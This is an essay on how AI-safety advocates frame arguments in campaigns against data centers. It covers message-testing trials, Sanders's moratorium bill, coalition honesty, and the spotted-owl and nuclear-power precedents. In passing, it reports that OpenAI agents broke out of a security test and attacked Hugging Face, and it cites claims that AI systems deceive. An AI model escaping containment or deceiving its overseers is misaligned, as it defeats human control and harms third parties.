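Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward. The arguments covered environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, among other harms. According to the founder's essay, the environment scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index is probably scaled to it, so the scores would show the order of the arguments and the rough distances between them, but not how many people would act.

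If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 315 people read each argument. With groups that small, a difference of 5 percentage points in the share willing to act could easily be due to chance. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring arguments is more reliable than the ranking of those in the middle.

Campaigners can trust the trial's ranking of arguments more than its finding about what predicts willingness to act. Because chance decided who read about the environment and who read about extinction, a later difference between the groups is probably due to what they read. Social Change Lab's summary in Waging Nonviolence calls environmental impacts "the strongest predictor" of willingness to act, a term for correlation. This probably means that reading about the environment raised people's willingness the most, but it could also mean that people who worried about the environment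 were already more willing to act.

People who felt angry were more willing to act, and anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. But nobody assigned participants to feel angry, so this correlation doesn't show that a campaign would gain supporters by making its audience angrier. Someone who already disliked technology companies might have felt angrier than other readers and been readier to act whichever argument she read. The same caution applies to two other factors that the essay says move people to act, a sense that the harm is happening now and concern for others.

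More than a quarter of the trial's participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Signing is better evidence of commitment than a stated intention, but the total covers all participants, so it can't show which argument produced the signatures.

The founder also cites a comparison from outside the trial. About 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching through London. The signers were also opposing a particular building, which they succeeded in stopping.

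In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, Social Change Lab said it wanted to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which has put over a third of its 2026 grants into groups organizing around data centers and AI. A climate funder would welcome a finding that environmental arguments work best, but this isn't evidence that anyone biased the result, and registering the plan in advance offers some protection. Social Change Lab also acknowledged in the proposal the most obvious risk, that messages that do well in a controlled test would fail in a real campaign.

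### What climate campaigners learned about side benefits

Climate campaigners have faced a similar choice for years, because people who don't worry about a warmer planet may still want cleaner air and cheaper energy. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues tested an appeal to such benefits, along with 16 other interventions, on 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026). One group read about the jobs, clean air and energy security that climate action could bring, and wrote about such benefits in their own lives. A control group watched a five-minute video on tying knots. Everyone could then take action, for instance by signing a petition, writing to a representative or giving money to an environmental group.

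The people who read about side benefits took no more public, political or financial action than the people who watched the knots, and changed their lifestyles no more. The most consistently effective approach described climate campaigns that had succeeded and how good it feels to take part. It raised public actions, such as committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points and political actions by 6. An appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred raised financial support by 6 points and also worked on Republicans.

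This study is evidence that self-interest doesn't always recruit better than the main cause, but it doesn't refute the two AI tests. Every action it offered was about climate, so a participant persuaded to care about cleaner air had few ways to act on that concern alone. By contrast, a resident who fears a higher electric bill can oppose the data center she thinks will cause it.

Another result supports the AI tests. Researchers taught one group how climate change affects household costs such as food, energy and health care, and corrected their mistakes about it. This group made more commitments to change how they lived and did more to promote climate action. People seem to have responded to a nearby harm but not to a nearby benefit, and the information about the harm was true. That should encourage an advocate who thinks she has to exaggerate local harms to get a response.

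The approach that increased public action most combined the cause with evidence that ordinary people can win. Both AI tests mainly compared harms, so they don't show whether an extinction warning would do better alongside an account of a successful campaign.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out nearer harms

An advocate might also keep quiet about extinction because she fears it would distract the board from her neighbors' bills. Political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested a version of this worry. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the catastrophe headlines made people more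 concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms. Present harms still worried them more than catastrophe did.

The experiments measured concern, and no local speaker presented the headlines, so the results can't show whether a county board would take Nora's point about the transmission line less seriously after she mentioned extinction. But they weaken the claim that raising one danger must push the other out of people's minds, which is some support for mentioning both.

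### Choosing what to emphasize and what to assert

Suppose an advocate believes that AI will put many people out of work and that this would be bad, though she worries more about extinction. If she talks about jobs first because a test found that jobs persuade people, she is still saying only what she believes. If the test had instead favored the claim that data centers will run wells dry, which she thinks is false, it would give her no reason to make that claim, because persuasiveness is not evidence of truth.

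In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, who defends data centers' environmental record, says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. But he objects to organizations that survey the public for whatever messages will turn people against AI, and he cites a large British message test, apparently Social Change Lab's, as an example. He recommends asking whether campaigners hold a consistent position or just promote whichever concern is working at the moment.

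Ng's suspicion is fair for some campaigns, but nearly all campaigns, including those run by AI companies, choose their words to suit their audience. A group should believe in a harm before testing messages about it. It could list every harm it sincerely worries about, with its evidence for each, and test only those. If it added a concern after that concern polled well, it should ask itself whether it would defend the concern to an expert.

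Several of the concerns in the tests come up in data center campaigns, and they don't all pass this check equally well.

**Jobs.** Many AI safety advocates expect AI to replace a lot of workers, so they can honestly raise job losses if they present them as a forecast. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a German study covering 2000 to 2020 that found no sizable effect of AI on workers' well-being, and Ng argues that some companies blame AI for layoffs that followed overhiring in the pandemic. An advocate who agrees with Ng would mislead people by quoting the total number of layoffs blamed on AI as if AI had caused them all. She should also check that the argument supports her demand, since blocking one campus may save no jobs if the company builds it in the next state.

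**Child safety.** An advocate can sincerely object to chatbots that form intimate relationships with teenagers. But Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm partly because of the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that the case of one teenager's suicide may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, and they consider stories like it useful "regardless of how common they may be". Like Nora's 146 million gallons, the story would be true but would lead listeners to a belief that the speaker has reason to doubt. The campaigner can tell it honestly by adding that nobody knows how often this happens. The story also has little bearing on a rezoning hearing, since rejecting the campus wouldn't change how a chatbot talks to a child.

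**Water.** Environmental harm ranked first in Social Change Lab's trial. This tempts advocates to make claims they don't believe, because the environmental arguments against data centers include the ones that informed advocates are most likely to reject. But the trial ranked environmental harm in general, and Seismic's message test didn't cover water. Neither compared an exaggerated claim about water with an accurate one about a utility's spare capacity on its hottest day, so the accurate claim might work just as well. An advocate who wants an environmental argument she believes could also talk about gas turbines running next to people's homes.

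An advocate in PJM's region can lead with electricity bills, because there is strong evidence that data centers have raised them. Elsewhere, she can say that bills may rise and explain who would pay for new power lines. Seismic didn't test a message about bills, so its results give her no reason to prefer this subject. The advantage of talking about bills is that the board can check what she says.

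Emphasizing nearer harms can still mislead when a speaker presents them as her own motive. An advocate who came because of extinction risk can say "This campus could raise our bills" without misrepresenting her motives, but "I'm here because of our bills" would be false. The difference is easy to miss when a campaign hands out sample testimony that begins with the speaker's reasons for coming.

### Using everyday concerns to win broader rules

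Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns on everyday harms to create what they call *policy demand*. When voters complain about AI for many different reasons at once, politicians have to respond, and their response can cover more than the original complaints. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules and inspectors could later deal with catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmentalism, in which air quality, wildlife and energy security gradually became one political cause.

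They don't claim that this will happen by itself. Politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, or opponents might dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. Campaigners would have to keep connecting each complaint to the need for broader rules. If they do so in public, their supporters will know what the campaign is asking for. A parent who signs a petition that lists independent audits has agreed to audits, whatever first made her angry. If the petition mentions only chatbots, she hasn't agreed to anything else the organizers use her signature to lobby for.

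Trippenbach and colleagues do not discuss whether campaigners motivated mainly by fear of extinction should tell supporters so. They acknowledge in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and other members of the AI safety community to act, but few people who see an advertisement about jobs will read it.

A data center moratorium fits this plan badly. It isn't one of the listed measures, and a county that bans construction for a year gains no new inspectors or test results. An advocate who cites message tests as a reason to join a moratorium campaign would still need to explain how the campaign leads to rules for AI itself.

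### What the tests leave out

None of these studies measured whether support lasts after people learn that the sponsor of a message about jobs or bills mainly fears extinction. An advocate would need that result most before deciding, on strategic grounds, to keep her motive to herself. Other experiments have tested how people react when a hidden motive comes out, which is closer to her situation, but they used different causes and motives.

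A researcher could test it directly by showing three groups the same accurate message about electricity prices. The first group would learn nothing about the sponsor. The second would also read a sentence from the sponsor saying it is mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI. The third would learn of that worry from a news story after reading the message. Everyone would then decide whether to sign.

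Suppose 30 percent of people sign when advocates keep quiet about rejecting the campaign's arguments, 24 percent when advocates say so openly, and 10 percent when the advocates' silence is exposed. Keeping quiet would win more signatures if nobody found out. At a 30 percent chance of exposure, keeping quiet would also average 24 percent, so openness would do better if the chance were any higher. These numbers are invented, and real ones could favor either approach. Message tests that measure only the first condition don't show which approach would win more signatures.

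The tests also provide little evidence about how long the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues surveyed their participants again two weeks later and found no remaining difference between the groups, but only about a quarter responded, too few to settle whether the effects had faded. A campaign against a data center can last for years, and the developer will reply in that time. An exaggerated claim that did well in a five-minute survey will then be checked against the utility's own figures.

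News can change the rankings as well. The founder's essay notes that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers to Social Change Lab in the week when a scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. Extinction could also rise in the rankings after a serious accident. An advocate who had spent the previous year talking only about bills would then have to explain why she had never mentioned extinction.

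## Campaigns whose members give different reasons

Warnings about extinction came last in both message tests, but Senator Bernie Sanders put one near the start of the best-known bill against data centers. Several groups campaigning for it talk about water and electric bills instead. Food & Water Watch, which began the national moratorium campaign with local and environmental arguments, now also asks Congress to ban *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

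### The text of the federal moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him. Transformer reports that a month earlier he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Berkeley offices of their Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sanders had very likely heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction from two of its best-known advocates, though the meeting doesn't prove that they influenced the bill.

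A bill's findings explain why its sponsors want the law. Sanders gives two in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He says experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI and have called for regulation and pauses "to ensure the safety of humanity".

He supports the warning with ten examples. Six are about machines replacing workers, including a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of white-collar jobs. Only one is plainly about extinction: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity. The tenth concerns a data center in Louisiana that would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. None of the findings concerns water, so an AI safety advocate who rejects the water argument could endorse them without repeating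 it.

Sanders would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release, so that they don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centers don't raise electric bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the approval of the communities they affect.

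One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium. Nora and her neighbors would accept different settlements, and this partly solves that problem because the moratorium would stay in place until Congress had dealt with both electric bills and the review of AI products. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium and settle for less.

Sanders would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, to stop companies from moving the work abroad. Other countries could still use chips they design and make themselves, but his bill would slow AI much more than a county ban, which a company can escape by building in the next county.

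### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez emphasized different harms. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez began with AI surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. She then asked for a pause until the country could address "the existential harm AI poses to our society", which may have meant extinction or severe damage to how people live. Sanders's office was clearer, describing the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" and warning of a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

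In his Wall Street Journal op-ed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders asked six times how the country could rush forward. He listed threats to jobs, human relationships, privacy and democracy first, then electric bills, scarce water and the environment, and finally the risk to the human race. The order doesn't show which reason matters most to him, since writers often save their biggest point for the end. But anyone who read the whole piece would know that he fears extinction as well as higher bills, so he wasn't withholding either.

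Sanders has since put catastrophic risk first among his reasons. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in September, Sanders answered that "the future of humanity is at stake", according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas are now pushing a separate bill, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes as a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place. That bill lets people support his position on catastrophic risk without taking one on electricity prices. It is also nearly possible to support his position on electricity prices without taking one on catastrophic risk.

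### How supporters and opponents took the mixture

Few of the bill's supporters repeat all of its reasons. The AAUP, a professors' association, comes close, endorsing the moratorium for "the safety of local communities and humanity", though its own complaint is about universities signing expensive contracts with AI companies. Our Revolution, a group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, cites water, energy, public health and local democracy. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues for the moratorium as a way to force democratic control over AI, not as the final goal.

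Press coverage also focused mostly on the familiar reasons. In the Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Daly (2026) described the bill's aim as protecting workers, consumers and the environment, and did not mention extinction. A resident who learned about the bill from that report could support it without knowing that its sponsor wanted to slow AI down to protect humanity.

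Daly reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. That objection addresses the AI safety advocate's goal of slowing AI, since a resident who wants lower electricity bills has no stake in who leads the AI race. President Trump had addressed the resident's concern by persuading seven companies to pledge that they would pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their data centers need. If the companies kept that promise, it could divide the moratorium's supporters by satisfying only some of them.

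Some on the left distrust the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that companies may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so fast, and ask why Congress doesn't use existing laws. This suspicion is a problem for Sanders, because nine of the ten examples behind his warning about catastrophe concern business leaders, most of them in technology. He can answer that Hinton and other scientists, who don't run AI companies, give the same warning. But a reader who thinks the executives are exaggerating has some reason to discount most of his examples.

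### Food & Water Watch and advanced AI

In June 2026 Food & Water Watch was still making the same case against data centers as in its letters to Congress. By mid-September it also had a petition for the Sanders and Casar bill. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the group tells supporters that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 percent. The letter it drafted for them to send objects, in terms most AI safety groups would use, to systems that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

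On November 13, ten days after the midterms, the group went further in an article under its own name, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*. Schlosberg and Jones (2026) warn that companies such as Anthropic threaten the economy, democracy and the planet, and want the country's leaders to "take the reins". In the title they call for slowing AI itself, which is what an AI safety advocate wants from a data center moratorium.

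Food & Water Watch has adopted the argument that AI is dangerous, asserting it in its own name and asking for a law to address the danger. It relies on what scientists and executives have said, but so do most people who believe in a technical danger. It still makes its older arguments, and the letter for the superintelligence ban also accuses AI companies of ruining communities with "dirty AI data centers".

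A skeptic could say that the group added the danger because it had become popular. Andrew Ng made that complaint about campaigners who promote whichever worry is working. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an October op-ed in Common Dreams from a partner organization of Food & Water Watch, cites a poll in which 79 percent of voters put safety ahead of innovation in AI. It presents both a moratorium and a superintelligence ban as ways for Democrats to win. But the group also had new evidence. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test in July and attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the group changed its mind because of these events, it was not being dishonest, even if its new argument also polls well.

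Food & Water Watch's other petition, *Congress*, raises a better question about honesty. It asks supporters to back the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, citing water, electric bills, the climate and the disruption of communities. It doesn't mention extinction, federal review of AI products or the export ban, although the bill deals with all three. The group says elsewhere that AI might wipe out humanity, yet it leaves that danger out when asking for signatures on a bill about it, whereas the usual suspicion is that AI safety advocates hide behind local grievances.

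The omission is probably harmless to most signers, who want data centers stopped and can read the bill. But a signer who wants cheaper electricity and a strong American AI industry might object to the bill's ban on chip exports. One more sentence would tell her that the bill would also require federal approval of AI products and restrict chip exports.

The petition's water figure, more than the use of 18.5 million households, is easier to defend than the December letter's because it is no longer limited to cooling.

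Other environmental groups are making the same change. In Georgia, David Kyler's Center for a Sustainable Coast objects to data centers for their effects on health, the environment and quality of life. In *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026), Kyler also reviews five proposals in Congress for controlling advanced AI, and doubts that safeguards will work because AI systems have shown an alarming ability to deceive. An AI safety advocate who speaks beside him doesn't have to introduce the subject of AI risk.

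### Big tents and conflationary alliances

AI safety advocates disagree about whether they want allies who have different reasons. In one online exchange about protests that combine many causes, an advocate reported, based on conversations rather than a survey, that most people in the field liked the idea of using the public's other worries about AI to increase support for shared policies. Another participant doubted this because many people were worried about *conflationary alliances*.

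Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, introduced the term "conflationary alliance" in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness". When he asked people what they meant by it, some described awareness of their own thoughts, others described pleasure and pain, and others something else. They seemed to be on the same side because they all agreed that consciousness was precious, but they valued different things. Critch argued that the members of such an alliance have a reason to keep the word vague, because defining it would reveal how little they agree on.

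A big-tent campaign is different because its members know that their reasons differ. A farmer who wants to save his land and a retiree who wants lower bills still agree on what a no vote means. But if they join a parent and an AI safety advocate in demanding a moratorium "until AI is safe", members can understand the demand differently. To the parent, it means that chatbots should stop harming children. To the advocate, it means that people should be able to control systems smarter than themselves. If companies then add good parental controls, the parent will think the campaign has won and leave, and the advocate will discover that an ally she had counted on had a different goal.

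Unlike the June letter's demand for "adequate regulations", the list of conditions in Sanders's bill reduces this risk, because each member can see what the others want before the ban ends. But the bill doesn't remove the risk. Sanders used "catastrophic consequences" to cover both robots in Amazon's warehouses and the death of everyone on Earth, so allies could agree on the phrase while thinking of different things.

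People who favor a broad alliance think the different worries have a common source. Alex McCoy, who then led the left-wing side of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers are "symptoms" of a small group of billionaires and executives having too much power and no guardrails. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, says advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

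McCoy's diagnosis may itself be a conflation. If unaccountable billionaires were the whole problem, public ownership would largely solve it. Sanders has proposed that the public own half of American AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But an advocate who fears that nobody can control a superintelligent system would be no safer if the government owned half of it, and might worry that the government would want its investment to grow. Sherman's metaphor has a related difficulty, since people who join him on a side road may not know he is driving somewhere else. He can avoid misleading them by telling them, and he does say in public that extinction is his main concern.

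The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular AI safety movement altogether. He thinks a movement that takes up everyone's worries would eventually drop its concern about extinction, and that the demands that draw crowds, including data center moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. He considers the field's best assets to be its expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and thinks a badly run movement could lose both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation to overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gives data center water use as an example in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

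Another objection in the online exchange was that talk of present harms mostly distracts from what the public needs to understand about AI. The participant who raised it wanted people to know that AI is improving steadily, that companies are trying to build superintelligence and automate AI research, that nobody knows how to control the motives of such systems, and that competition prevents any company or country from stopping alone. Audiences tend to imagine a better chatbot instead. The participant argued that the policies that would help, such as limits on how many advanced chips a private person can own or a pause negotiated with China, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger.

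The same participant would have felt differently if good policies were already politically possible and only needed more votes. The main question is whether more votes would be enough, and the answer probably depends on the policy. Counties have passed hundreds of moratoria without any shared view of superintelligence, since a ban on construction needs only a majority. A pause with China would have to survive years of negotiation, inspections and accusations of cheating. Supporters who joined because of their electric bills would have little reason to defend it once their bills went down.

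This argument also gives an advocate a strategic reason to be open. If the policies she wants depend on public understanding, she misses a chance to explain her concerns about AI whenever she mentions only utility bills at a hearing. Advocates who want a broad alliance can be equally honest, as long as each member gives their own reason. Their strategy becomes deceptive only if it requires some members to keep quiet about their reasons so that others will stay.

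### Data centers as an excuse

A remark in another online discussion could give the impression that advocates see data centers as a pretext. A participant wrote that voters in both parties were afraid of losing their jobs and of social changes they couldn't name, and were looking for an excuse to shut AI down. The participant called data centers a flimsy excuse and thought voters might need a better one, though not much better.

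This was a prediction about voters, not advice to advocates, made in a discussion of whether AI would divide the parties as climate change had. The participant thought data centers were unimportant and that the left was wrong to see them as a major water problem. The claim about the parties was only partly right. In the poll cited in the October op-ed, 55 percent of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities, but so did 85 percent of Democrats.

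The guess about voters resembles Ketan Joshi's view that complaints about noise and illness often stand in for resentment, and the Virginia experiment gives the guess some support. If the guess is right, many people who talk about water are closer to the advocates' views than they sound. An advocate could then ask them directly whether AI itself bothers them, but it would be dishonest to encourage the water claim instead.

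### Paying for other people's campaigns

An AI safety advocate can avoid making arguments she doesn't believe by funding people who do believe them. One advocate proposed this in an online forum when a crash in AI investment seemed possible and there might be little time to build a movement. The advocate suggested funding groups already resisting AI for their own reasons, including voice actors who object to companies copying their work, technology workers, investigators and Christian groups, as well as groups that campaign on extinction.

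The voice actor would be saying what she believes, and the donor would be making no claims. The proposal also called for giving without conditions, because many activists already suspect that wealthy AI safety donors want to direct them. A fund once canceled a promised grant for political reasons it didn't explain, and the recipient stopped working with the donor's community.

Paying to spread an argument is still a way of endorsing it. A donor who thinks a group's leaflet about dry wells is false can't justify paying for more copies by saying that the group is sincere. He could instead give to the voice actors, or fund the group's study of who will pay for a transmission line. He should also tell the recipients why he is giving, because they might plan years of work around his support without knowing that he would lose interest if another approach to AI safety looked more promising. Unconditional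 grants reduce that danger, but they don't remove it unless he also commits the money in advance.

### What AI safety groups have said about data centers

Humans First, which coordinated the first nationwide protests against data centers, began as a project of people at the Center for AI Safety, the organization that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) reports on the protests of July 18. Techstrong.it counts 18 protests in Texas and 11 in Georgia, and says protesters raised concerns about water, electricity, the environment, secrecy in permitting and the economic benefits that developers promise.

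In January 2026, two staff members of the center incorporated the group that became Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The center also lent the group money, which it had not repaid when Transformer published the article. Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group with left and right wings. In April it became a conservative organization led by Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader who helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

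Humans First mentions AI itself, but not prominently. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), Kremer announced a protest against data centers "and the dangerous AI systems being built within them". The protest website listed secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. A preview copy of the group's data center page, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with "existential risk". The group also says there that it does not support a national moratorium, so it is allied with Sanders's supporters only in local fights.

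Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people commit crimes or kill themselves. She doesn't seem to be hiding a fear of extinction behind complaints about noise. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped plan Humans First and left when it split into right and left, never believed that AI would ruin everyone, though he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. Neither had to pretend to fear extinction to work for the group. The people who set it up had a reason that neither of them puts first, and the protesters Transformer met in New Jersey knew little about the group beyond its name.

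Opponents have used Humans First's origins against it. The Examiner describes Trump allies wondering whether it was "astroturf", a campaign that only looks grassroots, because Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. Kremer replied that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and that the group had become independent before she joined. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, accused the group of posing as conservative, citing staff who had worked for left-wing causes and its use of a progressive organizing platform. Transformer, whose main funder is the same philanthropy under its new name, found that such criticism was mostly confined to social media and Washington but seems to have contributed to the April split. Kremer attributes the split to the left and right working too differently.

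These attacks were about money and party loyalty more than extinction. Humans First could have weakened them by saying on its protest website who had founded the group, who had lent it money and why. Local groups could then have decided whether they minded.

Felix de Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone who worries about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. He was describing the organization in general, but the same rule would work at a data center protest. A person who joins because she worries about her job knows that she is asking for a pause in AI development, so nobody needs to hide the demand from her.

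The most direct public statement of the case for opposing data centers because of AI itself came from outside the AI safety field. In *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (The Progressive, 2026), longtime social justice activists point out that the public has leverage over the largest AI systems because those systems need buildings, permits and power. They ask for a moratorium on new facilities and computing capacity "intended to train the largest frontier models" until there are enforceable standards for safety, the environment and transparency.

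When AI safety advocates demand a ban on training the largest models, the demand matches their reason, so a reader doesn't have to guess what would satisfy them. But it would be harder to use at a county hearing. A developer can truthfully say that it doesn't know what its tenants will run, and the ban wouldn't help a resident who wants to stop an ordinary data center.

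## When an unstated motive came out: the spotted owl, nuclear power and a 2026 attack advertisement

Three campaigns offer some evidence of how people react when they learn that a sponsor's main reason was different from the one it gave. Environmentalists protected old forests in the Pacific Northwest by going to court over the spotted owl. Critics accuse the Sierra Club of stressing the dangers of nuclear power to make it expensive. In 2026, a political committee backed by AI investors attacked a candidate over immigration enforcement. Because the claim about the owl was true and the attack on the candidate was at best misleading, comparing them helps separate anger at a motive from anger at a falsehood.

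### A true argument about an owl

The northern spotted owl nests mostly in *old growth*, unlogged forest whose largest trees may be hundreds of years old. In the 1980s the federal government was selling a lot of this timber in Washington, Oregon and northern California. Environmentalists wanted to save the forest for its beauty, its streams and all its wildlife. No federal law protected old trees as such, but several laws protected animals, and the owl needed old trees.

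In 1988 Andy Stahl, a forester at the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, told a law conference that the spotted owl was a "surrogate" for old-growth forest. The Fund was a law firm for environmental groups and was separate from the Sierra Club. Critics usually quote him as joking that if the owl hadn't evolved in the Northwest, environmentalists would have had to genetically engineer it.

In court, environmental groups argued that government agencies were breaking wildlife laws. The US Fish and Wildlife Service refused in 1987 to list the owl under the Endangered Species Act. The next year, federal judge Thomas Zilly ruled that the agency had disregarded expert opinion, including its own expert's, and hadn't justified its decision. The agency listed the owl as threatened in 1990.

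The order that stopped most of the logging came under the National Forest Management Act, although the Endangered Species Act gets most of the credit or blame. Regulations under the forest law required the Forest Service to maintain viable populations of native animals. In 1991 another federal judge, William Dwyer, found that the agency had no lawful plan for the owl and barred new timber sales in the owl's habitat until the agency adopted one. The Clinton administration's Northwest Forest Plan followed in 1994, and logging on federal land in the region fell by roughly 80 percent from its level in the 1980s.

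Many timber workers had suspected that the case was about more than the owl, and Stahl's remark seemed to prove them right. Critics of the Endangered Species Act still cite it as evidence that the owl was a pretext. A family in a mill town could take the remark to mean that they were losing their living for an animal the campaigners regarded as a tool.

The plaintiffs' love of old trees didn't make their argument about the owl false. In 1990 a committee of government scientists led by Jack Ward Thomas, a Forest Service biologist, concluded that logging was putting the owl at risk by destroying and breaking up its habitat. The judges asked whether the agencies had followed the law, which didn't depend on the plaintiffs' motive.

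The link between the owl and the forest was public too. One stated purpose of the Endangered Species Act is to conserve the ecosystems that threatened species depend on. The Forest Service itself used the owl as an *indicator species*, a less blunt term than "surrogate" for much the same idea. An indicator species is one whose numbers help show whether a type of habitat is healthy.

Still, the loggers learned something useful from the remark. Suppose biologists had found that the owls could thrive in younger forests everywhere, as some do in the redwood country of northern California. A campaigner who cared only about the owl would have accepted more logging of old trees, but one who cared mostly about the trees would have looked for another animal that needed them. Environmental groups also sued to protect the marbled murrelet, a seabird that nests in old forests, although it was in real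 trouble too. Anyone hoping to settle with the environmentalists needed to know which kind of campaigner they were facing, just as Nora's neighbors need to know what she would accept.

The spotted owl has kept declining since 1994, largely because the barred owl, a bigger competitor from eastern North America, has moved into its range. This decline does not refute the claim that logging endangered the spotted owl. But a campaigner who promised that saving the forest would save the owl promised too much, and people whose real aim is to protect the forest can easily make that mistake.

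An AI safety advocate who makes a true claim about electric bills is in much the same position as Stahl's colleagues, except that hardly anyone will check her claim as thoroughly. The timber industry had its own lawyers and biologists, years to prepare and a judge to hear its case. People at a county hearing have a few minutes each and often have to trust the speaker, so the advocate's motive matters more there.

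### The Sierra Club and nuclear power

The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, once accepted nuclear power. In 1966 its board agreed to a nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon on the California coast because the electric company had first planned to build on the Nipomo Dunes, which the club wanted to preserve. Members voted to uphold the decision the next year. Some favored nuclear plants as an alternative to dams in wild canyons.

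In January 1974 the club's board opposed new reactors until the country met several conditions. Some were about accidents, nuclear waste and the theft of material for weapons, but the board also wanted policies to curb excessive energy use and unnecessary economic growth. Anyone who read the resolution could see that the club objected to ever-growing energy use as well as to radiation.

Defenders of nuclear power say the club was more calculating in private. They quote a 1974 memo that they attribute to the club's executive director, Michael McCloskey, which predicted that the campaign about hazards would supply a rationale for more regulation and add to the industry's costs. The quotation circulates mainly among opponents of the club's position, usually without the rest of the memo, so the public resolution is better evidence of what the board wanted. Even if the wording is accurate, McCloskey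 may have believed in the hazards and merely told his board about another advantage of talking about them. He would have been dishonest only if he thought the hazards were false or badly exaggerated.

Some of the hazards were real. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in 1979, and the United States still has no permanent site for the spent fuel from its nuclear plants. But coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. A campaigner who said reactors were deadlier than coal plants was making a false claim, even if he sincerely wanted people to use less energy.

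That claim could also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Someone who wants less energy use but argues only about radiation may get a coal plant instead of a reactor. Similarly, if an advocate who wants less computing encourages unfounded fears about a data center's water use, the developer may switch to cooling that uses more electricity. The campus would then get built, and the neighbors might pay more for power.

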